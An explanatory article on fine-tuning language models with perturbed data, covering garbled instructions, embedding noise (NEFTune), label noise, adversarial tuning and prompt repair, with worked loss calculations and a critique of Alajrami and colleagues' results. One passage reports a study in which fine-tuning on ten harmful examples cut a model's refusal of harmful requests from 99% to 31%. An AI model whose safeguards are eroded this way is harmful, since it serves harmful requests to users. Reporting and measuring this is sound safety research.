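# How fine-tuning on perturbed data changes a language model besides its benchmark accuracy

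## What perturbed-data fine-tuning is and what it can change

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Developers first train it on a very large body of general text. They then usually fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset chosen for a particular purpose. The most familiar kind of fine-tuning is instruction tuning, in which the model trains on instructions paired with good responses and learns to follow requests instead of just continuing the text it receives.

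Most instruction datasets contain tidy text, but users mistype, leave words out and paste in text with broken spacing. Some developers therefore deliberately corrupt part of the training data. The altered examples are called perturbed data, and the unaltered ones are called clean. Robustness training is any fine-tuning meant to keep a model's behaviour steady when its input is perturbed.

Fine-tuning on perturbed data can also have side effects, which are unintended changes, good or bad. The model may write longer answers, be more or less confident in them, refuse different requests, or get worse at tasks the training didn't cover. Benchmark accuracy, the share of test questions a model gets right, may not reflect any of these changes.

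### Where the perturbation sits

The obvious place to perturb the data is the input text. In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) delete short function words, so that "Translate the sentence into French" becomes "Translate sentence French". They leave the response unchanged, so the model learns to give the right answer to a damaged request.

A developer can also perturb the embeddings instead of the text. An embedding is the vector, or list of numbers, that represents a token inside the model, and it often contains several thousand numbers. If a token's embedding begins 0.20, −0.50, 0.10, added noise might change it to 0.23, −0.52, 0.09 on one pass through the data and to something slightly different on the next. The result generally falls between the vectors of real tokens, so no typed text could produce it.

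The last place to perturb is the target answer, where errors are called label noise. In one experiment, *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) changes the labels of reviews from "positive" to "negative". The review text stays the same, but training now rewards the model for a wrong answer. Developers seldom want label noise, which usually enters a dataset through careless annotation or automatic collection. Researchers add it deliberately to measure its harm.

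### Why developers train on damaged text

Models still lose accuracy over small errors that a human reader would hardly notice. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered the wording or layout of questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing the correct answers, then tested eight models on the altered questions. Average accuracy for five of the models, in per cent, was as follows.

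| Model | Clean | Typos | Runs of extra spaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.64 | 74.36 | 72.15 |
| GPT-5 | 73.97 | 64.65 | 69.47 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 81.53 | 73.99 | 80.06 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.41 | 58.92 | 60.92 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.48 | 34.16 | 34.06 |

Models are sensitive to different perturbations. Typos lowered GPT-5's score by more than nine points, while Claude Opus 4.5 lost the most from stray spaces, which hardly affected Qwen 3 32B. Size helped only modestly among the Llama models, where the 70-billion-parameter model lost 7.5 points to typos and the 8-billion-parameter model lost 9.3.

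These results should be read with some caution because the default settings give each word a 50% chance of containing a typo, which is worse than most people's typing, and GPT-5 ran with its reasoning set to the minimum. More reasoning may not help much, though. When Romanou and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.5 reason step by step, its average loss under the most damaging word-level changes fell only from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

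Rewording the whole question, by contrast, lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by at most 0.38 points. The trouble seems to come from surface errors such as typos, probably because a typo can change the tokens completely. "Paragraph" may reach the model as a single token and "paragraphu" as several, so one wrong letter can give the model a different sequence. On programming tasks, some models also copied broken spacing from the prompt into their code, which then failed to run.

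### Training loss and held-out loss

Fine-tuning adjusts the model to lower the training loss, which is the average negative log-probability the model gives to the tokens of the target text. Take the instruction to translate "the cat is sleeping" into French, with the target "le chat dort", and count each French word as one token. If the model gives "le" a probability of 0.5, then "chat" 0.25, then "dort" 0.8, the negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22. Their average, 0.77, is the loss on this example. If further training raises the probabilities to 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9, the loss falls to 0.34. A model that gave every target token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

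Held-out loss is the same quantity measured on text that the developers kept out of training. Suppose a held-out three-word translation also starts with a loss of 0.77. After training, the model gives its tokens probabilities of 0.4, 0.25 and 0.5, so its loss rises to 1.00. If training loss falls while held-out loss rises across many examples, the model is memorising its training set more than it is learning to translate.

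Perturbation makes both numbers harder to interpret. A garbled instruction gives the model less information for predicting "le chat dort", so the training loss goes up even if the model handles clean requests as well as before. To compare a model trained on perturbed data with one trained on clean data, a developer needs to test both models on the same held-out text.

### What equal accuracy can hide

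Accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly, so two models can have the same accuracy while getting different questions right. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta et al., 2024) drew attention to these differences, or "flips", in compressed models, whose weights take up less memory than those of the original models.

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, has since counted flips across 1,707 published comparisons between a compressed model and its original. In 145 of them, the two models had identical accuracy, yet a median of 7.2% of the questions had switched between right and wrong. In the most extreme of these, a test of 198 questions, the compressed model lost 34 correct answers and gained 34 others, so about a third of the results changed. Gains and losses can cancel in the same way between any two models, including a model before and after fine-tuning.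 Fine-tuning, unlike compression, is not meant to preserve a model's behaviour, so there is little reason to expect it to cause fewer flips.

Other differences don't affect the score, most obviously answer length. Romanou and colleagues extract only the chosen letter from each multiple-choice response, as is common, so a model that writes only "B" gets the same mark as one that writes four paragraphs before "B".

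Fine-tuning can also change how confident a model is in its answers. A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six models before and after instruction tuning. For Qwen3 30B, accuracy on the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU barely changed, from 81.40% to 82.11%, but calibration error, a measure of the gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from 0.040 to 0.113.

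The direction of such a change is hard to predict. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) covers 216 combinations of models, text-generation tasks and confidence measures, and finds that fine-tuning made calibration worse in 112 and better in 104. Confidence often shifted without a change in output quality.

Benchmark accuracy also misses changes in refusals, because ordinary benchmarks contain no requests that a model ought to refuse. *RefusalGuard* (2026), a paper on protecting refusals during fine-tuning, reports experiments in which the model Gemma-2-9B was fine-tuned on ten harmful examples. After fine-tuning with a standard method, the model refused only 31% of the harmful requests in one test set, compared with 99% with the protective method. The standard method still gave higher accuracy on school mathematics, 70.5% against 60.4%, so a developer comparing only mathematics scores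 would have chosen the model that refused far fewer harmful requests.

Benchmark accuracy also does not measure how a model behaves on tasks outside the benchmark. A mathematics test, for example, cannot show whether a model has started to repeat popular myths or produce abusive text. Alajrami and colleagues therefore tested their models separately for truthfulness and toxicity, as well as running the usual benchmarks.

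### The need for a clean-trained control

Suppose a developer measures all this and finds that the model gives longer answers after fine-tuning on misspelt instructions. The misspellings may be the cause, or the responses in the dataset may simply be long, in which case fine-tuning on the same examples with correct spelling would have had the same effect. Comparing the model before and after fine-tuning cannot show which explanation is right.

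A clean-trained control separates the effects of the perturbation from those of fine-tuning itself. It is a second model that starts from the same point and goes through the same training on the same examples, without the perturbation. Changes that appear in both models come from fine-tuning, and only the differences between them count as side effects of the perturbation. The control is necessary because fine-tuning on unperturbed data can also change a model's calibration and refusals. Qwen3 30B lost calibration after instruction tuning that involved no perturbed data, and *RefusalGuard* reports weaker refusals after ordinary fine-tuning on harmless mathematics problems.

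The control can also change how large the intended benefit appears. In *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks*, Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026) compared three groups of code-writing models: the originals, models fine-tuned on clean data and models fine-tuned on perturbed data. They measured how much of its score each model lost when they perturbed the prompts. Fine-tuning on perturbed data usually lowered that loss by around 4% to 6%, and it improved robustness more than fine-tuning on clean data did. The clean-data models are a necessary control because any fine-tuning on code may make a model more robust, and comparing only with the originals would attribute that improvement to the perturbations.

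One control run may not be enough, because training involves chance, such as the order of the examples or which words get typos. In Singh's work on compression, two methods each needed a small sample of text for setup, and drawing a different sample reversed which method scored higher in five of eight comparisons. A small difference between a model trained on perturbed data and its control is similarly doubtful until it appears across several repeated runs.

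### Noise as a penalty on sensitivity

The classic reason to expect a benefit from noise is older than language models. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, proved that adding a little random noise to a network's inputs during training has the same effect as adding a penalty to its loss. The penalty grows with the network's sensitivity, meaning how much the output moves when the input moves. (Regularisation is the general name for penalties that hold a model back from fitting its training data too closely.)

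The simplest possible model shows why. Let f(x) = wx, where training sets the single weight w, and let the loss be the squared error (wx − y)² for a target y. Now add noise e to the input, with an average of zero and a variance of s². The error becomes (w(x + e) − y)², which multiplies out to

(wx − y)² + 2(wx − y)we + w²e².

Average this over the noise. The middle term vanishes because e averages zero, and e² averages s², so the expected squared error is

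(wx − y)² + s²w².

The first part is the ordinary error on the clean input. The second part is a penalty on the model's sensitivity to its input, because w is the model's slope.

If x = 2 and y = 6, the best weight without noise is 3, which gives an error of zero. Suppose the noise is +1 or −1 with equal chance, so that s² = 1 and the model receives 3 or 1 instead of 2. With w = 3 it outputs 9 or 3, so it misses the target by 3 either way and its expected squared error is 9. The best weight is now xy/(x² + s²) = 12/5 = 2.4, which lowers the expected squared error to 1.44 + 5.76 = 7.2. The model is less sensitive to noise, since a change of 1 in the input moves its output by 2.4 instead of 3, but on the clean input it now outputs 4.8 instead of 6. With much weaker noise, s = 0.1, the best weight is about 2.99 and the clean output about 5.99, so both effects nearly disappear.

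A real network's output is not a straight line, so Bishop approximates it near each training input by its slope and curvature. As before, averaging over the noise gives the clean loss plus an extra term multiplied by the noise variance. The part of that term that involves curvature vanishes at the best fit, to the accuracy of the approximation, leaving a penalty on the squared slopes. A similar result holds for cross-entropy, the type of loss used to train language models, but the 1995 proof covers separate yes-or-no outputs, not a choice among many thousands of tokens.

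The 1995 proof holds only if the noise is small, averages zero and is uncorrelated from one input number to the next. Noise in the embeddings can meet all three conditions, because embeddings are continuous and a developer can make the noise as small as they like. Deleting or shuffling words meets none of them. A word can't be slightly deleted, no opposite deletion exists to balance the first, and removing one word shifts the position of every word after it. Alajrami and colleagues offer regularisation as a "plausible explanation" for the gains they sometimes see from garbled instructions. This may well be right, but the 1995 proof does not establish it for that kind of damage.

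The argument also depends on the target remaining correct after the input is perturbed. A small change to an embedding usually leaves the target correct. But deleting "not" from "Which of these animals is not a mammal?" makes the stored answer wrong, which introduces label noise the developer didn't intend.

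## Llama and Qwen models tuned on garbled instructions

Alajrami and colleagues' experiment on garbled instructions is a good first case because the instructions are almost the only difference between their models. They took four base models, which had not yet been instruction-tuned, and tuned each one five times on the same examples, with a different amount of damage to the instructions each time. The version tuned on undamaged instructions is the clean-trained control.

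### Six kinds of damage

The four models are Qwen-2.5 with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1 with 8 billion and 70 billion. The 122,806 training examples come from three public datasets. GPT4-Alpaca supplied 52,002, with responses that GPT-4 wrote. Another 55,793 came from Super-Natural Instructions, which covers tasks such as classification and translation, and 15,011 came from Dolly, which people wrote.

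An example consists of an instruction, often some input text for the instruction to act on, and a response. Alajrami and colleagues damaged only the instruction. One of the instructions in GPT4-Alpaca is "Rewrite the given paragraph in a shorter, easier to understand form", and a paragraph about the internet follows it. The six perturbations turn it into something like this:

| Perturbation | Result |
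|---|---|
| Delete stop words (short function words) | Rewrite given paragraph shorter, easier understand form. |
| Delete a quarter of the words | Rewrite the paragraph in a shorter, easier understand. |
| Shuffle a quarter of the words | Rewrite shorter given paragraph in a easier, the to understand form. |
| Replace a quarter of the words | Rewrite the previous paragraph in a new, easier to understand it. |
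| Insert extra words | Rewrite the given paragraph in a shorter form, easier than to understand form better. |
| Misspell a quarter of the words | Rewrite the givdn paragraphu in a shorter, easier to understand frm. |

(The two deletion rows apply the rules by hand. The other four are the researchers' own examples.)

BERT, an older language model, chose replacement and inserted words that fit the context, so the altered instruction can read fairly well but mean something else. In the replacement row, "shorter" has become "new", so the instruction no longer asks for a shorter paragraph, but the stored response is still short. The perturbation therefore adds a little label noise as well as damaging the input.

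The five training mixtures contain 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% damaged instructions, split evenly among the six types of damage. Even in the 100% mixture, each instruction has only one type of damage, and most types affect about a quarter of the words, so a person could still follow most of the instructions.

The researchers trained with low-rank adapters, a method that saves compute by leaving the original weights fixed and training small matrices added alongside them. Each model went through the data once, at a low learning rate. Each update combined at least 128 examples, so there were at most about 960 updates. This fairly light training may be one reason the effects are small.

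### Gains and losses in accuracy

Alajrami and colleagues tested every model on three benchmarks: MMLU for general knowledge, BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) for difficult reasoning, and GSM8K for school mathematics. They also damaged the test questions in the same six ways and five proportions. The table below compares the control with the model trained on the 100% mixture, with the control's score first in each cell. The MMLU prompts contain five solved examples, and on BBH and GSM8K the models reason step by step before answering.

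| Model | MMLU, clean | MMLU, all damaged | BBH, clean | BBH, all damaged | GSM8K, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 74.3 → 74.3 | 68.9 → 69.2 | 66.8 → 66.6 | 50.6 → 53.8 | 80.6 → 80.0 |
| Llama-8B | 65.8 → 66.0 | 60.7 → 61.2 | 63.0 → 66.2 | 56.5 → 56.8 | 58.4 → 58.4 |
| Qwen-72B | 85.8 → 85.8 | 80.5 → 80.6 | 83.8 → 83.6 | 70.8 → 70.8 | 90.0 → 90.2 |
| Llama-70B | 78.1 → 78.6 | 71.4 → 72.8 | 81.8 → 81.7 | 70.1 → 70.8 | 82.3 → 82.0 |

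Seventeen of the twenty gaps are 0.7 points or smaller. Llama-70B's gain on clean MMLU, from 78.1 to 78.6, is about 70 questions out of roughly 14,000. Ordinary instruction tuning raised the untuned model's score much more, from 75.8 to 78.1.

Llama-70B has the most consistent gains. The model trained on the 100% mixture also beats its control on MMLU without solved examples in the prompt, by 0.9 points on clean questions and 1.2 on damaged ones. But the models trained on the 25%, 50% and 75% mixtures scored 77.9, 78.0 and 78.0 on clean MMLU with solved examples, slightly below the control. The benefit therefore appears only at 100% instead of growing with the amount of damage, and one lucky training run would produce much the same pattern.

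Some scores also fell. Llama-70B's score on clean GSM8K dropped from 82.3 to 80.2 with the 50% mixture, which matched the untuned model's score and so erased the benefit of instruction tuning on that test. Llama-8B lost a point on the same test with the 75% mixture. The largest loss on clean problems was in one of the two big models, although Alajrami and colleagues suggest that incomplete instructions may be especially harmful for small models on multi-step mathematics. The loss also didn't grow steadily with the share of garbled instructions, since Llama-70B scored 81.6 with the 75% mixture and 82.0 with the 100% mixture.

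The paper also concludes that the larger models show "substantial benefits" and the smaller ones inconsistent gains. But a substantial benefit is hard to see for Qwen-72B, whose five scores in the table moved by at most 0.2 points.

### Qwen-7B and the cost of clean tuning

Fine-tuning Qwen-7B on clean instructions lowered its score on BBH with every instruction damaged, from 54.9 before tuning to 50.6. Tuning on the perturbed mixtures lowered it less. The model scored 52.4 with the 25% mixture, 54.8 with the 50% mixture, 54.7 with the 75% mixture, and 53.8 with the 100% mixture.

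All of these models scored between 66.6 and 67.4 on clean BBH, so a developer who tested only on clean questions would have missed a loss of more than four points on damaged ones. The perturbed data mostly prevented a side effect of clean tuning, but didn't make Qwen-7B more robust than it was before tuning.

Clean tuning raised the other three models' scores on fully damaged BBH by 1.5 to 2.7 points. *LANTERN* (2026), a study of language models on noisy and transformed tasks, also found that instruction-tuned models generally withstand perturbation better than base models, so Qwen-7B looks like an exception.

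This exception also holds under only one style of prompting. Whether perturbed data helped or hurt Qwen-7B on damaged BBH questions depended on whether the model reasoned before it answered. When it had to answer directly, clean tuning raised its score on damaged questions from 14.5 to 43.2, and the 50% mixture raised it slightly less, to 41.9. The untuned model's low score may partly reflect trouble with the answer format, because it scored only 31.0 even on clean questions.

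### How far the scores can bear comparison

These differences are small enough that the uncertainty in each score matters. Alajrami and colleagues give standard deviations "over three runs", which could mean that they trained each model three times but much more likely means that they tested each model three times. The untuned models also have deviations, which can't come from repeated tuning. On clean MMLU the deviation is 0.0 for every model, and three separately trained models would rarely agree so closely. The deviation rises to as much as 0.7 as more of the questions are damaged, probably because each run damaged different words.

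If so, the deviations measure how much a score depends on the particular test damage, but not how much it varies by chance between training runs. Llama-8B's results suggest how large that chance variation can be. Its scores on clean BBH, from the 0% mixture to the 100% mixture, were 63.0, 66.0, 62.7, 62.9 and 66.2. The training damage is unlikely to have made scores jump about three points up, down and up again, so the 3.2-point gain for this model in the table above deserves little weight.

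The GSM8K results have a separate problem. Qwen-7B's control scored 80.6 on the clean problems and 44.6 when all of them were damaged. If a quarter of the problems are damaged, the score should lie between the two, near

0.75 × 80.6 + 0.25 × 44.6 = 71.6.

The reported score is 12.6, and it rises to 24.5 at 50% damage and 34.6 at 75%. For the other two benchmarks, the same calculation comes within 0.05 points of the reported scores at 25% damage. It predicts 72.95 for MMLU, compared with a reported 73.0, and 62.75 for BBH, compared with a reported 62.7.

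The strange GSM8K scores are close to what the models would get if every undamaged problem in a mixed test were marked wrong. A quarter of 44.6 is 11.2, half is 22.3 and three quarters is 33.5. All four models show the same pattern, whether or not they were tuned. A scoring fault is the most natural explanation, although this is inferred from the scores and Alajrami and colleagues do not state it. The mixed GSM8K tests are best left out of any argument about robustness.

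The score of 44.6 on fully damaged problems is easier to believe. If the perturbations changed the word problems themselves, deleting or replacing a number could make a problem impossible to solve, even for a model trained to be robust.

### Toxicity and truthfulness

Alajrami and colleagues measured toxicity with ToxiGen, which prompts a model to produce hateful text about demographic groups and counts the share of toxic outputs. They measured truthfulness with TruthfulQA, which contains questions that invite common misconceptions. Separate classifier models scored the outputs. All the prompts were clean, so any difference reflects a change in the model's general behaviour.

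Three of the four models gave TruthfulQA answers that were both truthful and informative most often after training on the 100% mixture, while Qwen-7B did best with no tuning. On ToxiGen, the two smaller models were least toxic with the 100% mixture and Llama-70B with the 75% mixture, but Qwen-72B did better with clean instructions. Alajrami and colleagues suggest that noisy instructions may make a model rely less on surface patterns and more on "robust reasoning".

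The size of these effects is clearer in a smaller experiment, in which Llama-8B was trained on one dataset at a time, with one type of damage applied to every instruction.

| Training data for Llama-8B | TruthfulQA: truthful and informative (%) | ToxiGen: toxic (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (untuned) | 33.5 | 85.4 |
| Dolly, clean | 32.8 | 87.4 |
| Dolly, stop words deleted | 35.0 | 85.2 |
| Dolly, 25% of words shuffled | 36.2 | 84.0 |
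| GPT4-Alpaca, clean | 60.2 | 91.1 |
| GPT4-Alpaca, 25% shuffled | 59.5 | 90.6 |
| GPT4-Alpaca, 50% shuffled | 58.5 | 90.1 |
| GPT4-Alpaca, 75% shuffled | 58.9 | 90.0 |
| GPT4-Alpaca, 100% shuffled | 61.3 | 90.2 |

The choice of dataset affects truthfulness far more than garbling the instructions does. Switching from clean Dolly to clean GPT4-Alpaca raises the score by 27.4 points, whereas shuffling words changes it by +3.4 on Dolly and by −1.7 to +1.1 on GPT4-Alpaca. Part of the difference between the datasets may come from fuller answers, since an answer must be informative as well as true to score well.

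The effect of shuffling on toxicity is less clear. Shuffling reduced toxicity in all five comparisons, which is some evidence of a real effect. Shuffling a quarter of the words in Dolly lowered it by 3.4 points, but no amount of shuffling in GPT4-Alpaca lowered it by more than 1.1. For comparison, changing the dataset raised it by 3.7 points. Every version of the model still produced toxic text at least 84% of the time.

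In the same experiment, ordinary fine-tuning on clean Dolly lowered Llama-8B's GSM8K score from 55.8 to 50.0 and its BBH score from 65.8 to 62.5. Fine-tuning on Dolly with stop words deleted from the instructions gave similar scores, 50.5 and 63.1.

Alajrami and colleagues promise in their abstract to assess "learning dynamics", but they give no training-loss or held-out-loss curves. They also did not measure calibration or answer length, either of which could have changed without affecting any of these scores. For example, adding random noise to the embeddings can make answers considerably longer.

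### Regularisation or an easy guess

Alajrami and colleagues favour regularisation as the explanation for why such heavily damaged instructions do so little harm. In their view, a model that meets many broken versions of an instruction learns to depend less on its exact phrasing. *Understanding how Language Models Learn Under Constrained or Noisy Settings* (Alajrami, 2025), a PhD thesis that includes this study, describes the noise in the same way.

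These models had little opportunity to overfit, because their training was gentle and they saw each example only once. Regularisation should help most when a model trains repeatedly on a small dataset, so it is a less convincing explanation here. Held-out loss curves would show whether the control was overfitting at all.

A simpler explanation, which Alajrami and colleagues also mention, is that the model can often work out the task from the rest of the example. If the input is a question with four lettered options, the model hardly needs an instruction to choose one. The test prompts also usually include solved examples (five on MMLU, three on BBH and eight on GSM8K), which show the model what kind of answer to give.

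This would also explain why Llama-8B trained well on GPT4-Alpaca with every instruction completely shuffled. It scored 62.3 on BBH and 58.0 on GSM8K, compared with 60.9 and 56.0 for its control. A shuffled instruction still contains all its words, and words such as "French", "sentence" and "translate" suggest the same task in any order. The responses also stayed intact. Alajrami and colleagues cite earlier research in which instruction tuning mainly changed a model's style and drew on knowledge it already had. If that is right, the model learns most of what it can from the responses.

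The two explanations make different predictions. If the task is easy to guess from the input, garbled instructions should neither harm nor help much, which fits most of the scores. They should do more harm when the input doesn't show what the task is. For example, the task for a paragraph about the internet could be to shorten, translate or criticise it, and only the instruction specifies which. A direct test would be to train one model with no instructions, or with instructions taken from other examples. If it did as well as the others, regularisation would not be needed to explain the results.

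A few sample answers from Llama-70B also suggest that performance depends on what information survives the perturbation. One BBH question requires picking the sentence with the correct adjective order. After training on the 100% mixture, the model answered correctly when the question had lost its stop words or contained typos. It failed when "following" replaced "correct" and when "sentence" and "order" were missing, two changes that left the question without a clear meaning. These are only four answers to questions with two options, so chance could account for some of them.

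Training on varied but well-formed instructions is a more direct way to reduce a model's dependence on wording. In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) trained four small and medium-sized models on 48 datasets, using several phrasings per dataset, and compared them with controls trained on one phrasing per dataset. They tested the models on tasks absent from the training data and scored answers from 0 to 1 by their overlap with a reference answer. For Llama-3.2-1B, the score under the least favourable phrasing was 0.210 for the control and 0.363 for the model trained on several phrasings. Giving the control extra training did not close the gap.

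These gains are much larger than those from garbled instructions, although the scale and the models differ. But on Llama-3.1-8B, the only model also used in Alajrami and colleagues' experiment, several of the multi-phrasing methods significantly lowered the worst-case score. After every method tested, the gap between the best and worst phrasings was still 40% to 57% of performance.

### Adding adversarial noise

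Bai, Li and colleagues combined garbled instructions with a second perturbation in *Enhancing NLU in Large Language Models Using Adversarial Noisy Instruction Tuning* (2025). Adversarial training means training on perturbations chosen to make the current model fail. Their method first damages an instruction, for instance by swapping in random words, so that a request for "the correct answer" becomes one for "the forty answer". It then adds a small random shift to the embeddings, calculates in which direction a further shift would increase the loss, and moves the embeddings that way up to a fixed limit. If X is the damaged example, y the correct answer and δ the resulting shift, the model trains on

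loss(X, y) + λ · loss(X + δ, y),

where λ sets the weight of the adversarial part. The method also measures how far the damaged instructions have moved from the originals, and begins with a smaller random shift if they have moved a long way. This keeps the two kinds of noise from overwhelming the model together.

Bai and colleagues tested three models on tasks such as finding names in a text and classifying news articles. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of correct items that a model finds with the share of its answers that are correct. With random word replacement, LLaMA3-8B improved on all eight datasets, by 0.2 to 1.8 points, and LLaMA2-7B gained up to 3.2 points.

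Most of these gains are larger than those Alajrami and colleagues found. But the models were trained and tested on the same narrow tasks, and the main comparison is between the full method and ordinary fine-tuning, so it can't show whether the garbled words or the adversarial shift produced the gains. Performance also declined when more than about 30% of an instruction's length was garbled. The evaluation didn't measure toxicity, truthfulness or calibration, so the method's side effects are unknown.

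### Repairing the prompt instead

A developer can also repair the prompt instead of fine-tuning the model. Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, asked a model to restore a damaged instruction before following it, a method they call self-denoising. The model receives a few examples of damaged and restored text, such as "the made coupling of condemns" and "the given pair of sentences". In the iterative version, the model repeats the repair until the text stops changing, up to five times.

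The experiments used Llama 3 8B Instruct and Flan-T5 Large on three classification tasks. The edits were more harmful than random typos because a search procedure looked for the ones that lowered accuracy most. The metric was the share of the original accuracy lost. A fall from 80% to 70%, for example, is a loss of one eighth, or 0.125.

| Method | Loss from altered characters | Loss from replaced words | Accuracy on clean instructions (%) |
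|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.077 | 0.174 | 80.1 |
| Iterative self-denoising | 0.015 | 0.125 | 80.0 |
| Iterative self-denoising with a fine-tuned repairer | 0.030 | 0.072 | 79.1 |
| Representation alignment | 0.053 | 0.113 | 79.8 |

The last row is a form of robustness training that adjusts the model so that a damaged instruction produces nearly the same internal vectors as the clean one. Simple repair worked much better than this training against altered characters and slightly worse against replaced words, probably because a model can usually recover "classify" from "clahsify", whereas a replaced word may leave no trace of the original.

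Repairing instructions before they reach the model leaves its weights unchanged, so its toxicity, calibration and behaviour on other tasks can change only if the repair step alters the prompt. The repair step can alter clean prompts too. The fine-tuned repairer gave the best overall protection but the lowest accuracy on clean instructions, perhaps because it sometimes rewrote instructions that needed no repair.

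Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Self-Robust LLMs*, argue against relying on repair because it adds cost and delay to every request, and a mistake at the repair stage carries through to the answer. The cost was less of a concern for Agrawal and colleagues, who repaired instructions that each apply to thousands of inputs, whereas a chatbot would have to check every new message.

Yang and colleagues instead trained models on pairs of clean and noisy prompts. Their method rewards similar predictions for both prompts in a pair and different predictions for an unrelated prompt. Across several types of noise, its average accuracy was 3.64% higher than that of CoIN, an earlier training method based on a similar contrast. CoIN may be a weak baseline, however. Sadrieh and Štefánik tested it on four models, and only one did better with CoIN than with different phrasings mixed into the training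 data.

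## Random noise in the embeddings, higher training loss and longer answers

Garbled instructions changed Alajrami and colleagues' models only slightly. Random noise in the embeddings can have a much more visible side effect. In one experiment, it made a model's answers almost three times as long.

The best-known method of this kind is NEFTune, short for "noisy embedding instruction fine-tuning". Jain, Chiang and colleagues tested it in *NEFTune* (2023), mainly on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. That model is now old, but developers still use the method and cite the original scores. For example, *Instruction Finetuning DeepSeek-R1-8B Model Using LoRA and NEFTune* (2026) adds noise while training a model to find company names, dates and sums of money in financial text, and cites the 2023 scores as evidence that noise helps. Those scores come from a benchmark that favours long answers, so it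 matters how much of the improvement comes from longer answers alone.

### How NEFTune adds noise

A training step starts in the usual way, by turning each token of the example into its embedding. NEFTune then draws a random number between −1 and 1 for every number in those embeddings, multiplies it by

α/√(Ld)

and adds the result. Here L is the number of tokens in the example, d is the number of entries in each embedding, and α is the noise strength, which the developer chooses. The model predicts the response from the noisy embeddings, and training adjusts the weights as usual. The finished model runs without noise.

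The scaling keeps the total amount of noise the same for every example. Take an example of 100 tokens and LLaMA-2-7B's embeddings, which have 4,096 entries each. The noise then consists of 409,600 random numbers. The square of a random number between −1 and 1 averages 1/3, so the squares add up to about 136,500, and the noise vector has a length of about √136,500 = 369.5 before scaling. With α = 5, the scaling factor is 5/640, or 0.0078, which brings the length down to 2.89. In general, the length is about

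√(Ld/3) × α/√(Ld) = α/√3,

because L and d cancel. An example of 400 tokens also gets noise of length 2.89, but each token's share is half as long.

This noise is too weak to turn one token into another. Jain and colleagues added noise to 5,200 training examples and found that the real token nearest to each noisy embedding was always the original one, up to α = 15, the highest strength in their main experiments. The classic argument that noise acts as a regulariser also applies to noise this small.

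Jain and colleagues measured the effect mainly with AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 open-ended prompts. A second language model, called the judge, compares each answer with one from Text-Davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The win rate is the share of comparisons that the tested model wins. The conference version of the paper, Jain, Chiang and colleagues (2024), gives win rates for LLaMA-1 at several noise strengths, with ChatGPT as the judge. The model scored 48.5% without noise, 49.7% at α = 1, 58.3% at 5, 62.0% at 10, 57.5% at 50 and 0% at 100.

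Later papers do not all specify the amount of noise in the same way. *Beyond Fine-tuning* (2024), a study of medical models, had its best results at α = 5, but its formula puts α inside the square root, which would make the noise less than half as large. The DeepSeek study gives only a "magnitude" of 0.1. If that means α = 0.1, the noise was probably too weak to have any effect. If it means that each number in the embeddings changes by up to 0.1, the noise on a 100-token example would match α = 64, which is well above the best setting for LLaMA-1.

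### Higher training loss and less copying

Jain and colleagues tested whether LLaMA-2-7B models trained on Alpaca had memorised it. Alpaca has 52,000 instructions with short responses from Text-Davinci-003. They trained one model with noise and a control without it, each for three passes through the data. They then measured both models' loss on the training examples with the noise switched off. The model trained with noise had a clearly higher loss than the control. But on Evol-Instruct, an instruction dataset that neither model had trained on, the noise-trained model's loss was slightly lower than the control's.

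A higher training loss can mean here that the model has memorised less, although it normally suggests that a model has learned less. This is possible because most instructions have many good answers and the dataset stores only one of them. Suppose an answer could begin equally well with any of four words. A model that has learned the task, but not this particular answer, gives each word a probability of 0.25, so its loss on the stored word is 1.39. A model that has memorised the answer might give the stored word a probability of 0.9, for a loss of 0.11.

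The second model has the lower training loss but does not write better answers. On a new question with four equally good openings, it may again give one of them a probability of 0.9 and split the remaining 0.1 evenly among the other three. Its average loss is then 0.25 × 0.11 + 0.75 × 3.40 = 2.58, while the first model's is still 1.39.

Jain and colleagues also tested directly for copying. They gave both models the training prompts and compared their answers with the stored ones on two standard measures of overlap. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. For "the cat sat on the mat" and "the cat lay on a mat", that series is "the cat on mat", four words out of six. BLEU counts matching runs of up to four words. The model trained with noise scored significantly lower on both, so less of its text matched the stored answers word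 for word.

These results fit the idea that noise reduces memorising, but answer length makes them harder to interpret. An answer that copies all 50 words of the stored one and then adds 100 more still gets a low BLEU score. Length also affects the loss comparison. Responses in Evol-Instruct are about five times as long as those in Alpaca, so a model that assigns more probability to long answers has an advantage there. A held-out part of Alpaca would have been a cleaner test.

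In the 2024 version, Jain and colleagues could recover much of the training text when they added noise to the embeddings while the model was answering. The model had therefore memorised more of that text than its answers to clean prompts suggested.

In *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern of losses without using noise, by training models to predict the instruction as well as the response. On LIMA, a set of 1,030 examples with long responses, this raised the training loss on the responses from 1.37 to 1.45 but lowered the loss on a different dataset from 1.32 to 1.17. BLEU overlap with the training answers fell on all seven datasets, by 0.85 to 7.02 points.

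However, the answers in that study did not consistently become longer. Jain and colleagues describe longer answers as the most visible result of reduced overfitting, but Shi and colleagues' results suggest that a model can memorise less without producing longer answers.

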